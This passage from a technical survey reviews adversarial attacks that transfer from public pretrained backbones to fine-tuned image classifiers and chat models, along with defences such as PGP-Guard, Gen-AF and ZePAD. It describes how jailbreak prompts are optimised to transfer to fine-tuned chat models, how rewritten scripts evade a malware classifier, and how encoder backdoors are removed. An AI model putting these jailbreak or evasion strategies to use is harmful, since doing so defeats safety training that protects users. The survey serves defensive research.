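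| DINO, DeiT | 1 | 63.4% | 85.1% | 26.6% | 47.3% |
| DINO, XCiT | 1 | 49.5% | 64.8% | 27.2% | 46.8% |
| All | 21 | 62.6% | 80.0% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Across the 84 combinations of backbone and dataset, the dataset accounts for about 78% of the variance in these rates and the backbone for about 10%. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two.

Image size might explain the difference between CIFAR-100 and Flowers, since the ImageNet encoder that Nern and colleagues tested was also much more sensitive on small images that had been enlarged, like CIFAR's. The number of classes can't explain it, because both datasets have about 100. Differences in clean accuracy may also contribute, since these rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack. The study doesn't report clean accuracy for each backbone.

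Missing clean accuracies are a particular problem for the backbones trained to restore colours. Their rates of 89.0% and 98.5% on the two CIFAR datasets are almost exactly what random guessing would produce. Some of these classifiers may never have learned to classify CIFAR images. The attacks might instead have been that strong, but the averages appear to include fully fine-tuned victims, which the study found hard to attack. Three of the five backbones also have exactly the same rate on Flowers, 24.91%, although they differ in architecture or pretraining data. Such a match would be unlikely if the rate reflected the strength of the attacks.

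Without these five, the dataset accounts for about 91% of the variance and the backbone for 4%. The remaining backbones' rates on CIFAR-100 still range from 64.4% to 85.1%. The pretraining method alone doesn't determine a backbone's vulnerability. The two DINO backbones were pretrained on the same images, but their rates differ by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100.

### The backbone attack

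The study's simplest attack needs no proxy. It runs projected gradient descent on the public backbone $g$ and maximises

$$1-\cos\left(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\right)$$

This is much like the loss of Zheng and colleagues, but applied to the backbone's final features instead of selected internal layers.

The attack starts from uniform noise. The noise is optional in the published algorithm but necessary with this loss, as with other feature-distance losses. The study doesn't compare different starts, so it provides no evidence on whether a learned start works better than a random one.

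The backbone attack transferred better than almost all the proxy attacks and came close to white-box performance. The researchers found it highly effective whichever dataset, weights and head depth the victim's developer had chosen. They also compared it with Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that work on the victim. Square did much worse, but it was a very weak baseline because they allowed it only ten queries per image, and they say black-box attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

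The backbone attack also changed the victim's output probabilities more than white-box attacks did, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The researchers take this as a sign that the backbone attack is more disruptive, but a large change in probabilities doesn't always cause an error. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the correct class falls from 99% to 51%, the divergence is 0.19 and the prediction stays correct. If that probability falls from 55% to 45%, the divergence is only 0.005, but the prediction becomes wrong.

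### Does fine-tuning information add anything?

It is surprising that the backbone attack beats proxy attacks that use more information. An attacker who knows the fine-tuning recipe also has the backbone and can ignore the recipe and attack the backbone, so the extra information can't make the attacker worse off. The result must therefore come from how the proxy attacks use that information. The backbone attack changes features, whereas the usual proxy attack increases the proxy's classification loss. Running both kinds of attack on the same proxies would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of loss.

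In a further test, the researchers tried to isolate the value of the backbone's weights. They fine-tuned two sets of models from the same SwAV backbone, one as victims and the other as proxies, using identical recipes except for the batch size. On average, attacking the backbone worked at least as well as attacking the matching proxies. The researchers conclude that having the backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing everything about the victim except its weights.

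That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proxies started from the same backbone. The attacker using them had both the backbone and the recipe, while the other attacker had only the backbone. The test therefore shows that also knowing the recipe didn't help these attacks. Testing the recipe alone would have required proxies built from a different backbone.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, found a case where knowing the task helps a great deal. They tested the same backbone attack on detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. Each detector had a small head on a frozen backbone. The success rates below count only images the detector classified correctly before the attack.

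| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Backbone attack | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Through a trained linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Through a trained surrogate head | 100% | 99% | 56% |

The backbone attack was only about half as successful as the white-box attack, although freezing the backbone should have given it ideal conditions. Adding one layer trained to recognise generated images raised its success by 33 points on CLIP and Swin and by 21 on DINOv2. A surrogate head that also used text descriptions of the two classes brought the attack close to white-box performance on all three detectors. In this comparison, the attacker trained these layers on the detectors' training data, so the gains show what an attacker who knows both the task and the data can achieve.

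The detectors' heads were probably insensitive to much of the shift in the features. A detector may depend on slight traces left by an image generator, and a perturbation can make an object hard to recognise without changing those traces much. The attacker can use the surrogate head to learn which features matter. The survey's strong results on four object-recognition datasets may therefore not extend to more specialised tasks, even when the backbone is frozen.

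### What the survey's breadth adds

Tests on a few models can give the wrong ranking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that a more comprehensive evaluation changed the ranking of existing transfer attacks, and that earlier tests had overestimated transfer. The survey has similar reversals. NPID had a much lower transfer rate than the colour-restoring backbones on CIFAR-10 but almost twice their rate on Flowers, so which kind of backbone looks safer depends on the dataset.

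The grid also allows comparisons that change one aspect of fine-tuning while holding the others fixed, repeated across many backbones. The survey can therefore separate the effect of the head's depth from the effect of freezing the backbone, which wouldn't be possible by comparing two published models that differed in both respects.

Still, the 352 models amount to far fewer than 352 independent tests, because the 16 models from one backbone share their starting weights, and 11 of the 21 backbones come from two pretraining tasks, restoring colours and solving jigsaws. Only two backbones are transformers, and six are versions of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The researchers built all the variants themselves, with one training recipe and no adapters or low-rank updates. All the backbones are self-supervised and all the victims are classifiers, so the results don't cover backbones trained on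 labels or victims that detect or segment objects.

The survey also lacks a control for inheritance, because every proxy starts from the victim's own backbone. The researchers could have used other models in the 336-model grid as surrogates, which would have required more attacks but no further training. For each victim, 320 of those models started from a different backbone, and 80 of the 320 were fine-tuned on the same dataset as the victim.

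## Inherited weaknesses in fine-tuned language models

Attacks on language models have no direct equivalent of the per-pixel budget, because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can a pixel. Instead, the attacker searches for added text that makes the model fail. Most recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The studies below test whether such weaknesses survive fine-tuning. None compares a learned start with a random one.

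### Trigger phrases for text classifiers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, used the pretrained model RoBERTa-large to find short phrases that stop it from guessing missing words correctly. They inserted these phrases into texts given to classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large for six tasks, including fake-news and hate-speech detection. An attack succeeded if any of three phrases changed a correct prediction. Five-word phrases succeeded on 49.9% of texts on average, compared with 17.7% for five random words.

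The same phrases succeeded on about 41% of texts when the classifiers were fine-tuned from BERT-large, a separately pretrained model. Most of the phrases' advantage over random words therefore seems not to depend on inheritance, although the comparison has no random-word baseline for BERT.

Xu and colleagues also found that conventional classifiers, which put a new output layer on the encoder and train the whole model, were not vulnerable to the phrases. The vulnerable classifiers kept the format of pretraining, filling a blank in a sentence such as "It was a ___ movie" and reading the label from the predicted word. They also learned from only 16 or 64 examples per class.

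### Jailbreaks that transfer from released chat models

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies eight public chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It calls them "pretrained", but their developers had already trained all eight to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The study therefore tests whether a chat model's weaknesses survive further fine-tuning, not whether a raw pretrained model's weaknesses survive the training that turns it into a chat model.

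The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. They trained for one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Without an attack, the released models and their fine-tuned variants refused nearly all the harmful test requests, so fine-tuning had not simply undone the safety training.

The main test used 100 harmful requests, and a language model judged the replies. A transfer counted as a success only if the prompt worked on both the released model and the variant. The table gives success rates for GCG, a standard gradient-based prompt search, and for the paper's method, which is guided by information from other fine-tuned variants. The figures for variants are averages over the five datasets.

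| Released model | GCG, on the released model | GCG, transferred to variants | GCG, white-box on variants | Guided, on the released model | Guided, transferred to variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 45% | 24.4% | 47.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13b | 24% | 9.4% | 29.6% | 82% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 34% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 96% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 43% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 100% | 89.0% |
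| Qwen-7b | 48% | 17.8% | 48.4% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 54% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7b | 64% | 24.4% | 65.0% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7b | 72% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 99% | 85.6% |

GCG worked about as well when run directly on the fine-tuned variants as on the released models, but only 36% to 56% of the prompts that worked on a released model also worked on its variants. Fine-tuning thus left the models about as vulnerable to GCG overall, but changed many of the prompts that work against them.

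For the guided method, the proportion that survived was 67% to 89%. Its transferred prompts succeeded more often than white-box GCG on every model, so GCG's white-box rate is not an upper limit. On Llama-2-7b, using the guided objective with a GCG-style search raised the average transfer rate from 24.4% to 56.6%, and changing the search procedure raised it to 69.6%. When the attacker could also query the variant, the guided method reached 79.4%.

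These rates depend on what the judge counts as harmful. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) warns that weak judges greatly overestimate transfer. Tan and colleagues had two people review 50 of the guided method's successes on one Llama-2-7b variant. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 replies and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13. Counting only replies with specific, usable content would reduce that variant's rate from 69% to about 51%.

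### Low-rank updates, preference training and quantisation

The researchers also tested the guided method on other versions of the variants trained on Alpaca, one of the general-instruction datasets. The table gives averages over the eight model families.

| Version | Average transfer rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| LoRA | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 66.9% | 54–76% |
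| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 8 bits | 76.3% | 62–86% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 4 bits | 73.5% | 57–82% |

Preference training rewards replies that a separate model, trained on human choices, rates highly. It caused the largest drop, about 8 percentage points, though it penalised moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits and involves no new training, so its two rows mainly show that rounding the weights doesn't stop the attack.

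LoRA and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same result here, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed much more of the DINO encoder's weakness than LoRA did. The mild training recipe may explain the small difference. Tan and colleagues found that transfer stayed stable when they varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, but they checked this on only one Llama-2-7b variant. For models that take both images and text, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images that jailbreak the base model often fail after full fine-tuning.

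Transfer also weakened in the largest models. In the LoRA tests on Alpaca, the rate fell from 72% to 66% to 61% as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3, it fell from 79% at 8 billion to 56% at 70 billion. The researchers did not fully fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter models.

### What the probe predicts

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the released model's activations could be used to predict which prompts will transfer. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a learned weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. The researchers generated prompts for 400 harmful requests, recorded the released model's activations at each layer, and labelled each prompt by whether it worked on both the released model and a variant. They trained the probes on labels from some variants and tested them on a variant left out of training.

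For Llama-2-7b, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off at about 75% or higher around the 15th layer. It stayed at that level when the unseen variant was the one trained on mathematics. Whether 75% is good depends on the base rate, the accuracy a simple rule would achieve. The figures below assume that prompts transfer at the same rates as in the main Llama-2-7b experiment.

| Prompts in the probe's test | Simple rule | Accuracy of the rule |
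|---|---|---|
| All prompts | Predict that no prompt transfers | 76% |
| All prompts | Predict transfer if the prompt works on the released model | 79% |
| Only prompts that work on the released model | Predict that every prompt transfers | 54% |
| Equal numbers of transferring and failing prompts | Guess at random | 50% |

The study doesn't make clear which row applies. It describes class balancing only for a separate probe, which predicts success on the released model. The transfer probe may also have been balanced, because lowering the accuracy threshold from 75% to 65% brought in more layers, so some layers scored below the 76% that always guessing the same class would achieve on unbalanced data. The researchers also required each layer they used to pass a permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, so the probe probably detected a real signal.

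The probe may have detected something that has little to do with fine-tuning. If the data included prompts that failed on the released model, the probe could score well by recognising those failures. With equal numbers of prompts that transfer and prompts that don't, knowing only whether each prompt worked on the released model would predict transfer correctly about 86% of the time, and an attacker can check that directly. A more informative experiment would use only prompts that work on the released model and test which of them still work after fine-tuning.

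Higher probe accuracy also didn't guarantee a better attack. Two non-linear probes reached 80.5% and 82.7% accuracy but produced transfer rates of only 2% and 3%, while the linear probe had 77.4% accuracy and a transfer rate of 69%.

It is also unclear how much the sibling variants, which come from the same released model as the victim, help the attack. The guided method combines a score for success on the released model with a score for transfer to the siblings. Raising the weight on the sibling score from 0.2 to 0.8 increased transfer to one variant from 56% to 66%. The researchers didn't try a weight of zero, so it's possible that much of the method's lead over GCG comes from attacking the released model more effectively.

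### Inherited or common to many language models

Tan and colleagues also computed guided prompts on each released model and tested them on fine-tuned variants of the others. The prompts that worked best on a variant usually came from its own parent model, but many mismatched pairs had success rates above 60%, close to the 62% to 83% for matched pairs. Prompts from Qwen-7b worked better on the DeepSeek variant than on Qwen-7b's own variant. Prompts from Llama-2-13b transferred worst, averaging about 37% on variants of other models.

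Part of the weakness is therefore shared by many language models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* finds that transfer increases with the strength of the prompt and the similarity of the two models' internal representations. Representations can be similar because the models share an ancestor or because they were trained in similar ways. The guided method may also favour widely shared weaknesses, because it looks for prompts that work on several siblings. This directly selects for prompts that keep working after fine-tuning, but doesn't distinguish those that do so because of an inherited weakness from those that would work on almost any chat model.

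GCG gives clearer evidence of inheritance. Prompts optimised jointly on Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b succeeded on 40.2% of requests to Llama-2-7b variants, but only 0.6% to 21.8% for variants of the other seven models. The rate was 2.8% on Qwen2.5-7b variants, and greater resistance to GCG can't explain this, because white-box GCG succeeded more often on them than on Llama-2-7b variants. Weaker attacks may depend more on peculiarities that fine-tuned variants inherit from their base model, while the guided method finds weaknesses that many models share.

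Research on tracing a model's origin provides a larger test, with unrelated models as controls. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised harmless prompts to make a base model slightly favour one of two randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments) at the start of its reply. A suspect model that shows the same preferences across many prompts probably descends from that base. They tested the method on five base models, with 463 further-trained and 230 quantised suspect models. It detected most descendants and almost never misidentified an unrelated model as a descendant.

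The descendants that Hu and colleagues' prompts missed tended to have lost much of their general ability, which suggests that inherited responses fade when later training changes a model drastically. But the researchers designed the prompts to be unique to one base model, so their results show that some responses are inherited, but not how much of a variant's vulnerability to jailbreaks is inherited.

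Even a test of whether one model derives from another can give a positive result for models that are only similar. In *ProFLingo* (2024), which also uses optimised queries, the lowest response rate among derived models was more than three times the highest among unrelated ones. But Mistral-7B-v0.2 had an exceptionally high rate for queries made on version 0.1, even though its developer had not fine-tuned it from that version.

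### A defence that rearranges the weights

The defence in *One Leak Away*, called PGP-Guard, changes the released model's weights before fine-tuning without changing its outputs. One part shuffles the hidden units inside each feed-forward block. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, then

$$(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x+Pb_1)+b_2 = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

because the activation function $\sigma$ treats each unit separately. The other part rescales numbers inside the attention blocks. Attention multiplies a query by a key, so multiplying the query by 10 and dividing the key by 10 leaves the product unchanged. For instance, 3 × 4 and 30 × 0.4 both equal 12. The defender keeps the permutation and scaling factors secret and fine-tunes the altered model.

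The guided attack's transfer rate fell from 69.6% to 18.2% on Llama-2-7b variants. Across all eight models, it fell to between 16.4% and 33.8%. The best of six existing defences reduced the Llama-2-7b rate only to 54.6%.

Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to the altered internal representation, which the attacker can't see. But a finished attack is just text. If the altered model gives the same reply as the released one to every prompt, the same jailbreaks work on both until fine-tuning begins, and hiding the representation gives no protection. The drop must therefore arise during fine-tuning, unless the alteration changes the outputs.

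Shuffling the hidden units can't explain it, because ordinary training updates a unit the same way regardless of its position. The same fine-tuning run would therefore produce a shuffled copy of the ordinary variant, apart from rounding errors.

Scaling can change the result of fine-tuning because common optimisers such as Adam take steps of similar size whatever the scale of a weight. Suppose the defender multiplies a query weight by 10 and divides the matching key weight by 10, and the optimiser then changes each by 0.01. In the original units, the query weight has changed by 0.001 and the key weight by 0.1. The same recipe therefore changes some parts of the model much more than usual and others much less, and the variant may end up further from its parent.

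The scaling may also fail to cancel exactly. Llama and many similar models rotate pairs of query and key values according to each word's position before multiplying them. Random scaling factors cancel after this rotation only if both values in a pair have the same factor. *One Leak Away* leaves the rotation out of its formula and doesn't report comparing the two models' outputs before fine-tuning. If the scaling damaged the model, fine-tuning would have had to repair it.

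Performance on ordinary tasks did not drop severely after fine-tuning. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 28.3% without the defence and 29.3% with it. The share of syntactically valid code answers fell slightly, from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other.

The mismatched-source results suggest that the defence does more than remove weaknesses inherited from the parent. If that were its only effect, prompts from the parent should still succeed about as often as prompts from unrelated models, whose success rates often exceeded 60%. The 18.2% success rate for Llama-2-7b is below even the average for the weakest unrelated source. The protected variants may have become harder to jailbreak in general, or they may give replies that the judge doesn't classify as harmful.

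Three tests would help explain the drop: trying the same prompts on the altered model before fine-tuning, applying the shuffle and scaling separately, and attacking the protected variants directly or with prompts from unrelated models. The researchers instead tested an attacker who tries to guess the secret. This attacker randomly altered copies of the released model, fine-tuned them and used the results to guide the attack. The best of ten attempts averaged 29.9% across three model families, compared with 25.3% for the original attack on the same families. This kind of guessing therefore helps the attacker little, but the experiment doesn't explain why the defence works.

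### Weaknesses that fine-tuning may create

A fine-tuned model can also have weaknesses that related models lack. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a related model trained for cybersecurity. Both models classified scripts written in PowerShell, a language for automating tasks on computers, as malicious or benign.

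Both models used a similar circuit, a small set of internal components that drives the decision. In both, the circuit started from the same attention head in the first layer and relied on heads in layer 12, although the most influential layer 12 heads differed. In Foundation-Sec, intervening on four of the layer 12 heads removed about 81% of the average margin between the malicious and benign scores and changed the verdict on 87 of 293 script pairs.

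Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing their behaviour, for example by abbreviating a command or changing its letter case. Foundation-Sec had classified the originals correctly but mistook some of the rewritten versions for benign scripts, whereas Llama made no such errors.

| Type of rewriting | Foundation-Sec, misses | Llama, misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
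| Commands reconstructed when the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of letter case | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

Sixteen of the 19 misses came from four techniques, each tested on only four scripts, so the totals don't measure how often such evasion would work in practice. Instructing the model to judge a script's overall purpose eliminated all the misses from one abbreviation but raised the misses on one set of letter-case changes from 5 of 43 to 12 of 43.

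In the cases that Fetterman traced, the inherited circuit still responded to the malicious content, but other computation before layer 13 reversed the circuit's effect on the verdict. A weakness of this kind would be hard to find by attacking Llama, because the shared circuit works normally there. So even when components survive fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model may not have the same weaknesses as the pretrained one.

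But the comparison doesn't prove that security training created the weakness. According to Fetterman, Foundation-Sec descends from the Llama 3.1 base model, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is its sibling, not its parent. The base model might have had the same weakness, and Meta's instruction training might have removed it from the Instruct model. The Instruct model also had a larger average margin for malicious scripts, 8.15 compared with 3.75, so a rewrite that lowered both scores by 4 points could change Foundation-Sec's average verdict but not the Instruct model's. The reversal before layer 13 suggests that margin size isn't the whole explanation, because the Instruct model's signal stayed positive there in the comparison Fetterman reports. Running the rewritten scripts through the base model would help show which stage of training introduced the difference.

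## Defences that try to break the inheritance

If a fine-tuned model is vulnerable because of features it inherited from a public encoder, changing those features should make perturbations computed on that encoder less effective. A defence that changes them also tests whether the vulnerability was inherited. The result is informative only if the model stays accurate, because no attack can change the predictions of a model that gives every image the same label.

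### Lower transfer and lower vulnerability

Suppose the pretrained encoder's Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$ and a defence changes it to $\mathrm{diag}(2,10)$. A perturbation along the old weak direction now moves the features only a fifth as far. But an attacker who has the new weights can perturb the other direction and move the features as far as before. The defence has therefore lowered transfer but not vulnerability, whereas changing the Jacobian to $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ would lower both.

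Ordinary fine-tuning can also lower transfer without lowering vulnerability, as the GCG results of Tan and colleagues showed.

A defence may make a fine-tuned model less vulnerable to attacks from its pretrained parent only by making it more robust in general, which would also protect it against perturbations from unrelated encoders. To show that the defence broke the inheritance, an experimenter would attack the model from its parent and from an unrelated encoder, both with and without the defence. Transfer from the parent should fall more than transfer from the unrelated encoder.

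### Defences that leave the weakness in place

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, from the group that developed AdvEncoder, first tests several existing defences on a traffic-sign task. Blurring the images, adding noise or corrupting them in other ways did not stop AdvEncoder, which still changed over 40% of predictions at the highest severity. Pruning the less important weights reduced the attack's success only slightly, even when 60% of the weights were removed, and by then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. Adversarial training of the classifier alone left attack success above 50% on average, as expected when the encoder is unchanged.

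Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the original's outputs, also left average attack success above 50%. The researchers don't specify whether the students started from new weights. If they did, the attack didn't need shared weights, and either imitation passes on the weakness or the attack exploits something common to most image models.

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before it reaches the encoder. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses an auto-encoder to process each image first, and reports better robustness on downstream tasks. Since the foundation model's weights hardly change, this result doesn't test whether its weaknesses survive fine-tuning.

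### Secure fine-tuning in two stages

The group's own defence, Gen-AF, retrains the encoder. In the first stage, the defender trains the whole model on adversarial examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the classifier. The encoder's lower rate is meant to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

The training loss also includes a term that preserves the similarities between images. Let $w^c_{ij}$ be a normalised distance between images $i$ and $j$ when both are clean, and $w^a_{ij}$ the same quantity when both are perturbed. The extra term is

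$$\sum_{i,j}\left[w^c_{ij}\log\frac{w^c_{ij}}{w^a_{ij}}+(1-w^c_{ij})\log\frac{1-w^c_{ij}}{1-w^a_{ij}}\right]$$

If a pair has a value of 0.2 both with and without the perturbation, it adds nothing. If the perturbation reduces the value to 0.1, the pair adds 0.044, which the defender multiplies by 20.

The second stage is meant to recover accuracy on clean images. The defender changes the weights of one layer at a time, within a limit, to measure how much this can raise the adversarial loss. The 20% of layers with the smallest effect then get ordinary training on clean images, while the others stay fixed.

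In Gen-AF's published algorithm, the defender computes the adversarial examples once, before the first stage. Standard adversarial training recomputes them on the current model throughout. Gen-AF may therefore teach the model to resist perturbations computed on its starting weights but not those computed on its final weights.

### Results of secure fine-tuning

The table gives averages over ten ResNet18 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker computed AdvEncoder's universal perturbation on each public encoder, with a budget of 10. ImageNet20 is a set of 20 ImageNet classes.

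| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | Gen-AF, clean | Gen-AF, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals-10 | 63.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Traffic signs | 89.1% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet20 | 71.9% | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| STL-10 | 64.0% | 67.2% | 56.9% |

The table leaves out SVHN because every encoder's ordinary accuracy on it is within 1.6 points of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains house numbers and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of objects, so such close accuracies suggest a copying error.

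Without the defence, AdvEncoder changed about 70% of predictions on average. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best comparison for accuracy under attack, because it tested ordinary models built on nearly the same encoders. On STL-10, the attack reduced those models' accuracy from 63.7% to 36.0%. Gen-AF thus cut the loss from about 28 points to 10.

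Accuracy on clean images rose in all five rows, although adversarial training usually lowers it. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, it also rose on most tasks, but fell from 93.1% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.4% to 78.8% on STL-10. Accuracy may have risen because the ordinary models' encoders were frozen or barely trained. If so, some of the robustness may also come simply from training the encoder on the new task, as it did for Zheng and colleagues' DINO model on SVHN. Training with Gen-AF's settings but only clean images would separate this effect from that of adversarial training.

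Gen-AF did not protect every encoder. The figures below are for ImageNet20 models whose encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, attacked with the stronger version of Ban and Dong's first-layer perturbation.

| Encoder | Gen-AF, clean | Gen-AF, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2+ | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| BYOL | 85.0% | 36.4% |
| NNCLR | 84.4% | 14.2% |

The three models were about equally accurate and had the same defence. A perturbation made on the public NNCLR encoder reduced the accuracy of its defended variant to 14.2%, so the attack still transferred after the encoder was adversarially trained.

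### Does the defence remove something inherited?

The same study includes a model trained from scratch, which inherits nothing, using TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The table shows accuracy on STL-10 under AdvEncoder perturbations computed on an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. The ordinary model's figures are from Lei, Yang and Zhang.

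| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the attacked encoder | 81.9% | 67.5% |
| TRADES, from scratch | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| TRADES, from the attacked encoder | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Gen-AF, from the attacked encoder | 82.1% | 77.5% |

TRADES almost completely stopped the transferred attack, whether or not the model started from the attacked encoder, so any extra weakness from the shared weights was gone. But the model lost so much accuracy that it did no better under attack than the ordinary model. Gen-AF kept the accuracy and prevented about two-thirds of the damage. The table doesn't include an ordinary model trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the original 14-point loss depended on inheritance.

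Changing the encoder's weights more did not reliably reduce attack transfer. In the first stage, raising the encoder's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 56.1%, while attack success fell only from 12.7% to 11.9%. At a rate of 0.01, clean accuracy fell to 24.5% and attack success rose to 31.5%. The defence therefore seems to depend more on what the encoder learns from adversarial examples than on how far its weights move.

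The clearest evidence on inheritance comes from applying Gen-AF to encoders with a backdoor, a response to a visual trigger that an attacker has trained into the model. After the defence, the trigger's success rate fell from 98.6% to 3.2% on traffic-sign images and from 99.1% to 30.7% on SVHN images, while clean accuracy rose on both tasks. The classifiers could only have got this backdoor from the encoder, so the Gen-AF training removed most of an inherited weakness. Naturally occurring weaknesses may behave differently, and this test also lacks the control with ordinary full fine-tuning.

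### ZePAD, one tuning for several tasks

Gen-AF has to retrain the encoder for every task. The defence of Lei, Yang and Zhang, called ZePAD, aims to protect many tasks after a single round of adversarial tuning, without any loss of clean accuracy. It combines three encoders:

1. The defender takes two public encoders with different pretraining methods and trains both on adversarial examples, using a similarity term almost identical to Gen-AF's.
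2. The defender trains a third encoder on local, clean images.
3. All three encoders are then frozen, and each gets its own small classifier for the new task.
4. At test time, the defence averages the three predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from encoder $i$, the weight of its prediction is

$$\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

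If the three predictions have highest probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.12. Lei, Yang and Zhang expect the clean encoder to be more confident on clean images and the adversarially trained ones to be more confident on perturbed images. The weighting matters little in practice. On CIFAR-10, it gave 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a plain average of the three predictions.

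The results in the next table test the claim about several tasks. All the original encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker knows only one of the two public encoders. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AdvEncoder, averaged over eleven pretraining methods.

| Task | Ordinary model | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 | ZePAD, tuned on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.6%, 52.0% | 84.9%, 73.2% | 82.5%, 73.1% |
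| Animals-10 | 88.5%, 54.2% | 92.1%, 73.9% | 98.1%, 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2%, 17.2% | 83.3%, 55.0% | 94.5%, 74.9% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1%, 33.2% | 65.3%, 51.3% | 73.4%, 62.5% |
| SVHN | 66.4%, 13.1% | 77.1%, 59.5% | 94.6%, 87.0% |

A single tuning carried over to other tasks, though tuning on the task itself usually protected much better. The exception was STL-10, the task most like CIFAR-10.

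The claim that the defence loses no accuracy is less secure when the defender tunes on traffic signs. Lei, Yang and Zhang report large accuracy gains on five other tasks and say that all the encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10. But their baseline accuracies for ordinary models are identical to those they give elsewhere for encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary models pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy would have fallen by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet20.

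They also mistakenly state that Gen-AF reduced accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, comparing an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with one pretrained on ImageNet. For the ImageNet encoder, Gen-AF raised accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69%.

### Outvoting the weakness

ZePAD's ablation, on Animals-10 with a DINO encoder, shows where the robustness comes from.

| Version | Clean | Attacked | Predictions changed |
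|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.0% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the clean encoder | 84.5% | 72.5% | 19.4% |
| Full defence | 91.7% | 74.7% | 22.0% |

The full defence raised accuracy under attack by 39 points, but adding two encoders without adversarial tuning raised it by 24. In that version, the attacked encoder kept all its weaknesses and the other two outvoted it. About 60% of the improvement is therefore not evidence that the defence broke the inheritance. The other two encoders resisted the perturbation better, which suggests that it was partly specific to the encoder it came from.

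The adversarial tuning added the remaining 15 points. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight of its similarity term from 1 to 10 increased average accuracy under attack across five encoders from about 47% to 80%, while clean accuracy stayed near 93%. Preventing the perturbation from rearranging the features thus protected the predictions, which fits the view that transferred attacks work by changing those features.

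Lei, Yang and Zhang also test what they call a white-box attacker, who knows both public encoders but not the tuned weights or the third encoder. Against this attacker, ZePAD kept 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on SVHN, but only 52.4% on ImageNet20. With SwAV and MoCo v2+ as the public pair, ImageNet20 accuracy fell from 68.7% to 30.8%. Larger budgets also weakened the defence. Against an attacker who knew only one public encoder, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.5% at a budget of 10 to 57.8% at 16.

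### Robust pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning

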